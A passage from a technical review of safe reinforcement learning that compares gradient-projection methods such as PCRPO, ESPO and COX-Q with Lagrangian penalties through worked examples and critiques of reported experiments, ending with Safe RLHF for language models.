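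Suppose all three driving costs are 0.1 over their limits and $H$ is the identity. The solution is $(0.1,0.4)$, which makes the car steer more carefully and drive slightly faster. This step lowers the lane and low-speed costs by 0.1 each and the collision cost by 0.3. In terms of the original gradients, it puts a weight of 0.4 on lane keeping, 1.3 on minimum speed and zero on collision avoidance. The method therefore leaves out the redundant collision constraint, as GradS might, but only after checking that the step also brings the collision cost within its limit.

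Yao and colleagues object that SDAC's approach works only with trust-region algorithms and is hard to extend to others, whereas GradS can be added to any Lagrangian method. The optimisation problem may also have no solution if the safety gradients directly oppose each other.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) instead combines several constraints into one risk signal that depends on how serious the violations are, and follows the direction that lowers it. This avoids choosing between constraints at each update, but the combined signal can fall while an individual cost rises.

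### Several rewards as well

Some tasks also have several rewards. A delivery robot might need to be fast and save energy, with separate limits on collisions and falls. Usually, no single safe policy is then best on every reward. In their work on safe multi-objective learning, Li and colleagues call a policy safe Pareto optimal if no other safe policy does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. They compare only safe policies because the best trade-offs without constraints may break the limits.

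*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) extends CRPO to this problem. When every cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the method combines the reward gradients with a version of CAGrad. Otherwise, it picks any cost that is over its limit and takes a step to lower that cost alone.

Conflicting constraints can make these repairs slow. In the driving example with a step size of 0.01, a lane-keeping step lowers the lane cost by 0.10 and raises the low-speed cost by 0.03. Three minimum-speed steps undo that rise but add 0.09 to the lane cost. After these four steps, the lane cost is only 0.01 lower and the low-speed cost hasn't changed. A single step in Kim and colleagues' recovery direction, the same length as the lane-keeping step, would lower both costs by about 0.008.

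Gu and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, their method's constraint violation and its gap to a safe Pareto-optimal policy both shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. The guarantee on the gap is weaker than it sounds, because they measure it as the smallest weighted average of the reward gaps over all possible weightings, which is just the smallest gap on any single reward. A safe policy that maximised speed and ignored energy use would have no positive gap by this measure.

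In one experiment, Gu and colleagues compared their method with LP3, a Lagrangian-style method for several rewards, on a walking robot. They report rewards above 600 for movement and 800 for height, against about 250 and 800 for LP3. Their 2024 preprint has the first two figures swapped, with more than 800 for movement and 600 for height. By the preprint's figures, their method scored higher than LP3 on movement but lower on height.

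Kim and colleagues' full method, CoMOGA, treats rewards as constraints too. While the policy is safe, the method looks for the smallest step that keeps every predicted cost within its limit and raises each reward by a target amount. The target is the largest increase in that reward possible within the trust region, multiplied by a weight for how much the user values that reward. One policy network takes these weights as input, so the user can change the trade-off after training.

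The method's updates lower no reward to first order, but this restriction also limits the method. Once the policy reaches a good trade-off, moving to a different one usually means giving up some of one reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policies may therefore cover only a narrow range of the possible trade-offs. The update is also zero when the policy is so close to a limit that no step meets all the targets, even if a smaller gain in reward would still be safe.

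Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on two-legged and four-legged robots that had to follow speed commands and save energy while meeting constraints on balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. CoMOGA met all three constraints on both robots and offered the best range of trade-offs, measured by how much of the space of possible rewards its policies covered.

They also replaced each main part of the method, one at a time. When they used a plain weighted sum of the rewards, the robots stayed safe but covered less of that space. When they used Lagrangian multipliers for the constraints, safety became unstable. The first result is stronger evidence for avoiding gradient conflict than PCRPO's experiments provide, because that replacement left the constraint handling unchanged. But it concerns conflict between rewards, not between reward and safety.

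## Can gradient conflict guide how the agent collects data?

The methods described so far use gradient conflict to choose a policy update. Two others use it to guide how the agent collects data for that update. ESPO (efficient safe policy optimization) changes how much data the agent collects, and COX-Q (constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning) changes which actions it tries.

### ESPO collects more data when gradients conflict

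Gu and colleagues kept PCRPO's three zones and added a rule for the number of steps collected before the next update. If $X$ is the usual number, then

$$X_{t+1}=\begin{cases}X(1+\zeta^+) & \text{if the gradients conflict},\\ X(1+\zeta^-) & \text{otherwise},\end{cases}$$

where $\zeta^+$ is zero or positive and $\zeta^-$ is between $-1$ and 0. On the Reacher task, the usual batch is 16,000 steps, with $\zeta^+=0.1$ and $\zeta^-=-0.3$. ESPO therefore collects 17,600 steps after a conflict and 11,200 otherwise. Outside the slack band it follows only one gradient, so it doesn't count any conflict there and uses the smaller batch.

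The reasoning is that an update that helps both objectives is easier to find when their gradients agree. Conflict narrows the range of directions that harm neither objective, so a noisy gradient estimate is more likely to lead to an update outside that range.

But the cost estimate that selects the zone comes from the same data. In the earlier SafetyWalker example, this estimate had a standard error of 5 with 16 full-length episodes. Halving the batch to eight episodes raises the standard error to about 7, which is larger than the slack of 5 in PCRPO's main settings.

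Gu and colleagues also prove that collecting more data for updates where the gradients conflict, and less for the others, can reduce the total needed. Projection raises the weights on the gradients in conflicting updates, so estimation errors matter more there. Suppose errors matter twice as much in one update as in another, and each step of data reduces the error by the same amount in both. If the agent adds 1,000 steps to the first update, it can remove 2,000 from the second without increasing the total error. The proof doesn't establish how large the saving is.

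### Where does the saving come from?

Every method in the experiments ran for 500 updates. The competing methods used 8 million steps on the first three tasks below and 10 million on the other two. The last column, inferred from the totals, gives the share of updates that must have followed a conflict if $\zeta^+$ and $\zeta^-$ stayed fixed throughout training.

| Task | Batch change with and without conflict | Steps used by ESPO | Saving | Implied share with conflict |
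|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | +10%, −30% | 5.7 million | 29% | 3% |
| SafetyWalker | 0%, −50% | 6.2 million | 22.5% | 55% |
| Humanoid Standup | 0%, −50% | 5.1 million | 36% | 28% |
| Hopper, speed limit | +10%, −40% | 7.3 million | 27% | 26% |
| Ant, speed limit | +10%, −40% | 7.6 million | 24% | 32% |

The paper's headline saving of 25–29 per cent matches the averages for the two benchmarks, which are 29 per cent for the first three tasks and 25.5 per cent for the last two. Savings on individual tasks range from 22.5 to 36 per cent.

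These figures depend on how often conflicts occurred and how far the researchers chose to shrink the batches. They don't measure how much data each method needed to reach a given level of performance. On Reacher, conflict was so rare that ESPO behaved almost like a method with a fixed batch of 11,400 steps. On SafetyWalker and Humanoid Standup, $\zeta^+$ was zero, so batches could shrink but never grow, and the trade in the proof didn't take place.

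ESPO still performed well with less data. Gu and colleagues report that it earned higher reward than CRPO on all three Safety-MuJoCo tasks without breaking the cost limit. ESPO's reward was higher than PCRPO's on Reacher and comparable on Humanoid Standup. They used at least three random seeds. They don't report running PCRPO with a smaller fixed batch, which would be needed to show that the conflict rule caused these results.

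One ablation on SafetyWalker comes closer. Increasing the batch by 20 per cent during conflict gave more reward than leaving it at the usual size, when both versions cut the batch by 50 per cent otherwise. The increase raised training time from 58 to 67 minutes, while CRPO took 71. However, spreading the same extra data evenly over all updates might have helped as much.

The comparison of how often each method optimised reward also says little about batch size. These are the counts for Humanoid Standup.

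| Method | Reward only | Reward and cost together | Cost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPO | 298 | 199 | 3 |
| CRPO | 178 | None | 322 |

The 99.4 per cent mentioned earlier for ESPO combines the first two columns. ESPO made 59.6 per cent of its updates on reward alone, against 35.6 per cent for CRPO. ESPO's band ran from the cost limit of 1,400 to 1,700, and it counted every update in that range as partly for reward. PCRPO might show a similar pattern, but the comparison does not include it.

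### Why exploration can break the limit

ESPO and PCRPO are on-policy. Off-policy methods usually need less data because they reuse it, but the policy that collects the data may be unsafe even when the trained policy is safe in tests. *SHAPO* (2026) therefore defines the main aim of safe exploration as limiting the total cost of all policies run during training while still learning one that earns high reward.

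Many off-policy methods explore optimistically. They train several critics, networks that predict future reward or cost, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The agent then favours actions whose reward might be high. If the trained policy chooses actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the exploring version moves the mean to

$$\mu_E=\mu+\eta\,\Sigma d,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{d^\top\Sigma d}} .$$

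Here $d$ is the direction of exploration and $\delta$ limits how far the exploring policy can differ from the trained one. If $d$ points only towards higher reward, the walker may stay just below its speed limit in tests, but whenever it collects data it may push harder with its joints and break the limit.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, include cost in the direction. Their method, ORAC, favours actions with a high optimistic estimate of reward and a low optimistic estimate of cost. In their example of a maze with a short, risky path and a longer, safer one, a cautious agent could get stuck and take neither, while ORAC found the safer path. But optimism about cost makes poorly understood actions look safer than they may be. Li and colleagues point out that ORAC doesn't enforce the cost limit while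 collecting data.

### COX-Q projects the exploration direction

Li and colleagues designed COX-Q to control this cost. Its $g_r$ and $g_c$ are gradients with respect to the action, so they show how to change the current action to raise predicted reward or lower predicted cost. It uses the inner product $\langle u,v\rangle_\Sigma=u^\top\Sigma v$ because its exploration formula multiplies the direction by $\Sigma$.

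When the predicted cost is above the limit, COX-Q starts with the Lagrangian direction $d_0=g_r+\lambda g_c$. If that direction would lower reward or raise cost, COX-Q replaces it with the nearest direction that does neither:

$$d=\arg\min_u\|u-d_0\|_\Sigma^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle g_r,u\rangle_\Sigma\ge0,\quad\langle g_c,u\rangle_\Sigma\ge0 .$$

The paper's first lemma solves this problem. With $g_r^+$ and $g_c^+$ for the projected gradients, as before but with the new inner product, the solution simplifies to

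$$d=\begin{cases}d_0&\text{if }d_0\text{ harms neither objective},\\ g_r^+&\text{if }d_0\text{ would raise cost},\\ \lambda g_c^+&\text{if }d_0\text{ would lower reward}.\end{cases}$$

The lemma also lists a fourth case, in which $d_0$ harms both objectives. This can't happen, because the squared length of $d_0$ equals $\langle g_r,d_0\rangle_\Sigma+\lambda\langle g_c,d_0\rangle_\Sigma$, which would be negative if both inner products were negative.

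For example, suppose a car is approaching a slower vehicle, and its action consists of acceleration and steering. Let $g_r=(2,0)$, which points towards speeding up, and $g_c=(-1,1)$, which points towards braking and steering away. Let $\Sigma$ be the identity matrix.

| Multiplier | Lagrangian direction | Problem | Direction COX-Q uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | Raises cost | (1, 1) |
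| 1.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | None | (0.5, 1.5) |
| 3 | (−1, 3) | Lowers reward | (0, 3) |

COX-Q does not change the direction when the multiplier is between 1 and 2. Outside that range, it compensates for a multiplier that is too small or too large. Li and colleagues call this step Policy-MGDA, but its solutions are closer to PCGrad's because they use a projected gradient instead of the shortest weighted average of the gradients.

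### Shortening the step to fit the budget

The second lemma sets how far the action moves. Let $m$ be the rate at which the average cost estimate rises along $d$, and let $r=b-\hat Q_c$ be the unused budget, where $\hat Q_c$ is the critics' average prediction of future cost from the current state and action. The new step length is

$$\eta^*=\begin{cases}\eta&\text{if }m<0,\\ \min(\eta,\ r/m)&\text{if }m>0\text{ and }r\ge0,\\ 0&\text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

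If the car in the example is within the limit, COX-Q explores towards reward alone, so $d=(2,0)$. With $\delta=0.5$, the full step has $\eta=0.5$ and increases the acceleration by 1. If the average cost gradient matches $g_c$ apart from its sign, then $m=2$ and the full step would raise predicted cost by 1. If the remaining budget is only 0.3, COX-Q cuts $\eta$ to 0.15. The acceleration and the predicted cost then each rise by 0.3, which uses up the remaining budget.

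The two lemmas work less well together when the car is over the limit. With a multiplier of 0.5, the first lemma gives $d=(1,1)$, which leaves cost unchanged. This makes $m=0$, so the second lemma sets the step to zero. In practice, the first lemma uses an optimistic cost estimate and the second uses an average estimate, so $m$ is rarely exactly zero, and a small difference between the estimates can determine whether the agent takes a full step or none.

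Li and colleagues describe similar jumps near the optimum, where they act as extra noise in the actions. To reduce them, COX-Q also adjusts $\delta$ during training, so that the agent explores less when recent costs exceed the limit and more when they are below it. The published formula has the wrong sign, so it would do the opposite. For exploration within the limit, the paper's main text uses $g_r$ alone, but its pseudo-code uses $g_r+\lambda g_c$.

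Even a correct implementation doesn't guarantee that each action is safe. The agent still adds random noise around the shifted mean, and both lemmas assume accurate cost estimates.

### Results on robots and simulated roads

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q with ten random seeds on four walking robots with speed limits. It needed less data to learn than the on-policy methods and kept its training cost near or below the limit, especially in the middle and later stages. The other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one robot. COX-Q's test costs were close to zero, which the researchers consider a strength. But by the earlier argument about the optimum, a policy that leaves most of its cost budget unused could probably earn more reward.

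An ablation on these tasks separated the effect of exploration from that of COX-Q's critics, which predict a range of outcomes instead of a single average. The critics accounted for most of the gain in reward. Adding either ORAC's or COX-Q's exploration raised the training cost, but only COX-Q's kept it within the budget.

The driving test used three scenarios: overtaking on a highway, crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and turning at a T-junction. The researchers trained each method with a single random seed for 512,000 steps, then tested it in 2,000 runs. They set the cost limit near zero to make gradient conflicts frequent. Unsafe training events are collisions and departures from the road after the first 5,120 steps.

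| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking | Test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Overtaking | Unsafe training events | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection | Test timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Intersection | Unsafe training events | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
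| T-junction | Test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| T-junction | Unsafe training events | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian) is an off-policy method that deliberately estimates cost on the high side and doesn't explore optimistically. During training, COX-Q had more unsafe events than CAL in all three scenarios, with 7 to 8 per cent more in overtaking and at the T-junction, and 52 per cent more at the intersection. But COX-Q had fewer collisions in testing. For a real car, CAL's safer training might matter more than COX-Q's safer final policy.

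The comparison with ORAC is more informative about exploration, because the researchers gave ORAC the same type of critics as COX-Q. COX-Q cut unsafe training events by 48 to 69 per cent. ORAC had slightly fewer collisions in overtaking, but it failed to finish 887 of its 2,000 runs in time.

Each method was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. At the intersection, 12 and 18 collisions in 2,000 runs are too close to tell apart, even ignoring variation between training runs. None of the methods came near the cost limit. Each unsafe event costs 10 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, which allows roughly one event in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q did best at the intersection, with 14 collisions and departures from the road in 2,000 runs, seven times that rate.

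The baselines also differed from their original versions. ORAC's code was not public, so Li and colleagues implemented it themselves. They couldn't find settings that made the original design stable on the speed-limit or driving tasks, so they gave it new critics. They also ran CAL with one training update per step of data instead of the original 20, because frequent updates made it too cautious when costs were rare.

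### In navigation, conflict was rarely the problem

COX-Q's exploration rule made little difference on five navigation tasks, where a robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy methods, and clearly more on three harder tasks. But versions of COX-Q with ORAC's exploration, or with no optimistic exploration, performed about as well.

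The reason is that the conflict rate was under 10 per cent in early training, so the exploration rule had few conflicts to resolve. Li and colleagues suggest that conflict was rare because reward and cost were on similar scales, so neither dominated, and because hazards and goals were sparse, so most gradients were close to zero.

This rate isn't directly comparable with the shares inferred for ESPO, because COX-Q counts a conflict only if the combined direction would harm one objective. In the car example, the two gradients are 135 degrees apart, but they don't conflict by this definition when the multiplier is 1.5.

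Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in tasks with rare costs was underestimated cost, not exploration. Early in training, the critics predicted too little cost, and the agent broke the limit in both training and testing. Projection can't correct this error. For example, if the true cost is 30, the estimate is 20 and the limit is 25, COX-Q treats the action as safe and doesn't look for a conflict. Underestimation may therefore have lowered the number of conflicts COX-Q found.

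### Why learned cost estimates come out too low

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced CAL in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* to deal with this problem. They explain that a policy trained to minimise estimated cost tends to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9.

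The error then spreads, because the critic uses its estimate for one state as a training target for earlier states. Stored data makes the error worse, since much of it came from older policies and may not cover what the current policy does. Errors in reward estimates matter less, because those estimates only need to rank actions correctly. Cost estimates must be compared with a fixed limit, so even a small error can move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

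CAL trains several cost critics and estimates a policy's cost as the average of their predictions plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If five critics predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the multiple is 0.5, the estimate is 10.7 instead of 10. This makes the agent safer but can rule out good policies. With a limit of 10.5, CAL would reject this policy even if its true cost were 10. To make this less common, Wu and colleagues add a penalty that stabilizes the policy near the limit, so that the critics train on more data from there and their predictions get closer together.

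On-policy methods have the same problem. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares cost estimates from CPO and the PID Lagrangian method with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated cost during training. To correct this, the researchers store recent unsafe states in memory and add an extra cost when the agent reaches a similar state. This can help only after the agent has encountered some unsafe states.

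### Correcting an action before it runs

A safety filter replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one before the agent carries it out, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes. If a car's policy outputs an acceleration of 3 and the highest safe value is 1, the car accelerates at 1. The filter works in both training and deployment, and can guarantee safety at every step. By contrast, gradient manipulation changes only how the policy learns, and a CMDP limits only the average cost.

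The guarantee requires knowing which actions are safe in each state, whereas PCRPO and COX-Q need only observed costs. Filtering also hides information from the learner. The filter changes proposed accelerations of 3 and 5 to 1, so both earn the same reward and the agent has no reason to prefer 3, which is closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

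*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) uses corrected actions only for training. When the cost critic predicts that an action is unsafe, the method samples nearby actions, looks for one with a lower predicted cost and trains the policy towards it. The agent still carries out its original action. The method doesn't need to know the safe actions in advance, but it gives up the filter's guarantee and depends on the cost critic. To reduce the critic's error, *SGPC* subtracts the gap between the critic's average prediction and the average cost observed in recent training. Liu and colleagues call this correction a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different lengths of time.

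## Does projection do better than a well-tuned penalty?

PCRPO, ESPO and COX-Q all project conflicting gradients. A penalty also combines the reward and safety gradients, but it doesn't test for conflict and usually takes less computation. Projection is therefore worth using only if it weights the two gradients better than a tuned penalty would.

### Every projected update contains a multiplier

Projection amounts to a weighted sum of the original gradients, so PCRPO's joint step has the same form as a Lagrangian step. Let $k=-\langle g_r,g_c\rangle$, which is positive when the gradients conflict. Apart from its length, the joint step is $g_r+\lambda_{\text{proj}}\,g_c$ with

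$$\lambda_{\text{proj}}=\frac{1+k/\|g_c\|^2}{1+k/\|g_r\|^2}.$$

For $g_r=(2,0)$ and $g_c=(-1,1)$, $k=2$ and the formula gives the multiplier of $4/3$ found earlier.

A Lagrangian method can also control the length of its updates. Belouadah and colleagues explain that the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian divides the update by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier doesn't produce an oversized step. For example, a multiplier of $4/3$ gives weights of $3/7$ on reward and $4/7$ on safety. The division doesn't change the update's direction.

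Fan and colleagues derive the multiplier implied by BSPG. With the sign of the safety gradient converted, it is

$$\lambda_{\text{BSPG}}=\frac{k}{\|g_c\|^2}+\frac{\beta\,(J_c-b)}{\|g_c\|+\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, the first term is 1, which is the weight that keeps cost constant to first order. The second term works like the proportional term of a PID controller. With $\beta=1$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the multiplier is about 1.35 when the cost is 0.5 above the limit and about 0.65 when it is 0.5 below.

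As $\lambda$ rises from zero, $g_r+\lambda g_c$ covers every direction between the two gradients. PCRPO's joint steps always lie in that range, so a penalty with the right $\lambda$ can produce the same directions. Projection only changes how the method chooses the weight. BSPG can leave the range because its multiplier can be negative when cost is below the limit.

### Which weights move the policy to the limit?

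The earlier problem with a speed $x$ and a wobble shows how much the choice of weight matters. Once the wobble is gone, the reward gradient has length $2(2-x)$ and the safety gradient has length $2x$ in the opposite direction, so a weight of $(2-x)/x$ on safety balances them. A smaller weight speeds the walker up, and a larger one slows it down. The cost limit is 1, so the best safe speed is also 1.

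| Weight on safety | Speed 0.8 | Speed 1.0 | Speed 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for balance | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Two-sided projection | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| BSPG with β = 1 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At each speed, projection gives exactly the weight that keeps the walker at that speed, so PCRPO can stall anywhere in its slack band. With the fixed penalty, the walker speeds up at 0.8 and slows down at 1.2, so it reaches the best safe speed from either side. BSPG's weight changes the walker's speed in the same directions.

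The fixed penalty works here only because its constant suits the limit. If the limit were 0.81, the best safe speed would be 0.9 and the right constant would be 1.22. A Lagrangian multiplier can adjust to this value during training.

PCRPO as a whole responds to the cost, but only coarsely. When the cost is below the band, its weight on safety is zero. When the cost is above the band, it ignores reward, which amounts to an infinite multiplier. Within the band, two policies with the same gradients get the same weight on safety, even if one's cost is just under the upper edge and the other's is just over the lower edge.

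### What can projection do that a multiplier can't?

Projection finds a weight that improves both objectives, which a learned multiplier may miss. To first order, a multiplier harms neither objective only if

$$\frac{k}{\|g_c\|^2}\ \le\ \lambda\ \le\ \frac{\|g_r\|^2}{k}.$$

In the running example this range is 1 to 2. If the same two gradients were 170 degrees apart, the range would be only 1.39 to 1.44, and a multiplier that oscillates by even 5 per cent would be outside it much of the time. The implied multiplier is always within the range. COX-Q combines the two approaches. When predicted cost is over the limit, its projection has the same effect on direction as clipping the learned multiplier to this range.

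However, a useful step doesn't always improve both objectives. At a speed of 0.8, the walker has unused budget, and the useful step raises cost to gain reward. At 1.2, the useful step gives up reward to lower cost. Both steps require a multiplier outside the range that improves both objectives. Projection is most useful before the policy reaches a good trade-off, when a step can still improve both.

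A second advantage of projection is that its implied multiplier comes from the current gradients, so it responds without the lag that makes a Lagrangian method overshoot. The drawback is that noise in the current batch affects it directly, whereas a multiplier that accumulates over many updates averages some of that noise away.

Projection also adapts to the scale of the rewards. In the example, if rewards triple, BSPG's first term rises from 1 to 3 and PCRPO's implied multiplier rises from 1.33 to 3.43. A fixed penalty would need retuning, and a learned multiplier would need time to increase.

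### Fewer settings, or different ones?

Gu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their methods have no multiplier to tune. Lim and Yoo also consider multipliers hard to tune in problems with several constraints, and quote an earlier paper's remark that tuning can be "as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

There is some evidence that a penalty method's safety depends on its tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* varied the derivative gain of the PID method. On the pushing task, the violation rate was 51 per cent with a gain of 1 and 99.8 per cent with a gain of 0.001. However, a gain of 0.01 gave almost the same average cost as a gain of 1, with a higher reward. On the button task, the violation rate was above 99 per cent at all three gains tested, so adjusting this setting alone could not have made the policy safe.

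Stooke and colleagues, however, reported that PID control made training less sensitive to its settings. The evidence therefore suggests that default gains can fail badly on a new task, but it doesn't support a general claim that multipliers are unmanageable.

Projection methods also have settings to tune. ESPO keeps PCRPO's slack settings and adds weights for the two projected gradients and two factors for the batch size. BSPG has fewer settings, with one coefficient for the pull towards the limit and one cap on the estimated distance.

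Projection also needs a separate gradient for each objective, whereas a penalty method can subtract $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and compute a single gradient. The second gradient added little to PCRPO's training time, probably because most of that time was spent running the simulator. The overhead can be much larger in multi-task learning, where computing gradients is a larger share of the work.

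### Weighted sums caught up with gradient surgery

Researchers in multi-task learning have already compared gradient manipulation with tuned weighted sums. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, by Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, is one of the main comparisons. It compares unitary scalarization, which trains on the sum of the task losses with equal weights, with PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods, using the same code and choosing settings by grid search.

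Three of the benchmarks involved images: reading two overlapping digits, recognising 40 facial attributes, and labelling street scenes while estimating depth. No method consistently beat the plain sum. PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data on the faces, and about 30 per cent longer on the street scenes, which had only two tasks.

The other benchmark was Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks on which Yu and colleagues had reported a large advantage for PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues strengthened the plain sum with three standard techniques: storing more past experience, discouraging large weights in the policy network, and normalising each task's rewards when sampling from stored data. With these changes, the plain sum matched PCGrad on the 10-task set. On the 50-task set, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. One run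 on the 50-task set took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* attributes the plain sum's low score in the original PCGrad paper to the lack of reward normalisation. Without normalisation, tasks with larger rewards can dominate the update, and PCGrad partly compensates by changing the task weights. Normalising the rewards addresses the same problem with much less computation.

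In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested tuned weights instead of equal ones. They trained small models to translate English into French and a second language. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine training data mixtures and six learning rates, to find the best trade-offs that a weighted sum could reach.

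With Chinese or German as the second language, PCGrad, MGDA and the other specialised methods all gave results on the weighted-sum curve, each at a different point. For English into French and Chinese, the methods' weights hardly changed in most runs, so the methods behaved much like fixed weighted sums. With Romanian, which had far less training data, a weighted sum with weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave better results on new text than any specialised method.

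The two papers disagree about equal weights. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient on the street scenes, even though one loss was about ten times the other. On the same dataset, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Xin and colleagues also think the specialised methods only choose different trade-offs, while Kurin and colleagues suggest these methods reduce overfitting.

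Both papers attribute many of the reported gains to weak baselines. On the face dataset, Xin and colleagues measured test errors of 9.23 per cent for the summed loss and 9.35 per cent for PCGrad. Earlier papers had reported errors from 8.69 to 10.01 per cent for PCGrad, a range about ten times the gap between the two methods.

Their translation experiments also show why repeating a run with new random seeds isn't enough. When they simulated researchers who each try only three widely spaced learning rates, the best result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of rates as with the random seed. Safe reinforcement learning papers commonly report variation across seeds but run competing methods with default settings, so the reported variation leaves out this larger source of error.

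### Does this apply to a cost limit?

Xin and colleagues leave the question open for reinforcement learning. The Meta-World result partly answers it, but it concerns many equally important tasks rather than one reward and one safety limit. Overfitting to a fixed dataset is also less relevant to an agent that keeps collecting new data.

The theory carries over better to constrained RL. If the losses are convex, every best trade-off between them minimises some weighted sum of them. In a finite CMDP, reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so a similar result holds. For any cost limit above the lowest possible cost, the best safe policy also maximises reward minus some constant times cost.

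But a fixed penalty may not single that policy out. In the earlier example, the sprinter earns 1,800 more reward than the careful walker but also takes 900 more speeding steps. Suppose that mixtures of these two give the best trade-offs. With a penalty of 2 per speeding step, both walkers and all their mixtures score the same. The sprinter scores highest with any penalty below 2, and the careful walker with any penalty above 2, so no fixed penalty favours the mixture that uses exactly 25 speeding steps.

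Projection has the same difficulty here. Moving along these mixtures always trades reward for cost at the same rate, so the gradients are exactly opposite and the projected step is zero. To reach 25 steps, a method must respond to the measured cost, as BSPG and a learned multiplier do. But a learned multiplier may keep switching between the two walkers, so that only the average cost over many updates is near the limit.

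The tuning budgets also differ. A weighted sum matched the specialised methods after a search over nine mixtures, and Xin and colleagues acknowledge that such a search often takes too much compute. A cost limit makes the search easier, because the measured cost shows whether the penalty is too high or too low. Projection should therefore be compared with a multiplier with well-chosen gains, which carries out this search within a single run.

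### Comparisons in safe reinforcement learning

Lim and Yoo provide the closest comparison, running PCRPO, CRPO and PID-Lagrangian methods on the same multi-constraint tasks. They were testing their own method, LOCU, so they had no stake in whether projection or a penalty did better. But they kept the published multiplier rules for the Lagrangian methods and don't describe an equal search over settings for PCRPO. PCRPO's band ran from 75 to 125 per cent of each limit on the circular-path tasks, and from 75 to 100 per cent on the walking robots.

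With two constraints, PPO-Lagrangian was so unstable that the agents didn't reliably follow the circle, and the researchers left it out of later tests. PCRPO had the convergence trouble on walking robots described earlier, but the researchers' version picked one cost from those inside the band and projected reward against that cost alone, so an update could still conflict with the other costs. Its failure may therefore come from the extension to several constraints rather than from projection itself.

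*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark, found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest of the types it tested, but they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. Methods based on CPO kept rewards high but became unsafe on complex robots. The benchmark came out before PCRPO, so it doesn't show whether projection would have done better.

OmniSafe's published scores don't provide this comparison either, because they were measured under a much looser cost limit than PCRPO's test on the ant. BSPG's only benchmark test included no Lagrangian method.

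We know of no comparison between projection and a penalty that uses the same training algorithm, data and number of tuning runs for both. The claim that projection beats a well-tuned penalty is therefore untested, and the multi-task results are a reason to doubt it.

Testing directly whether projection helps would take little effort. Researchers could record PCRPO's implied multiplier at every joint step, then train again with the same band but a constant multiplier equal to the recorded average. If the constant did as well, the benefit would come from the band and the average weight rather than from projecting at each step. Comparing both versions with a PID multiplier tuned over the same number of runs would show whether either is better than controlling the penalty directly.

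## Does the idea carry over to training language models?

A chatbot's developers want it to be helpful, but for some requests the most helpful answer is also harmful. We can treat helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. The chatbot is then the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Other trained models usually estimate the reward and cost, whereas in robot control a simulator usually supplies them.

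### Safe RLHF learns a multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the Lagrangian method to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its responses. Crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and labelled each one safe or unsafe. From these judgements the researchers trained a reward model $R$ and a cost model $C$, whose score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response, the problem is

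$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le b .$$

The researchers first required every response to meet the cost limit, then applied the limit to the average cost because they couldn't guarantee the stricter version. An average limit is weaker here than it was for the walker because costs can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 have an average cost of −0.8, which meets a limit of zero.

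Only the last stage of Safe RLHF is reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot generates its own responses and learns from their scores. The earlier stages use supervised training on stored examples to produce the starting chatbot, the reward model and the cost model, and involve no exploration.

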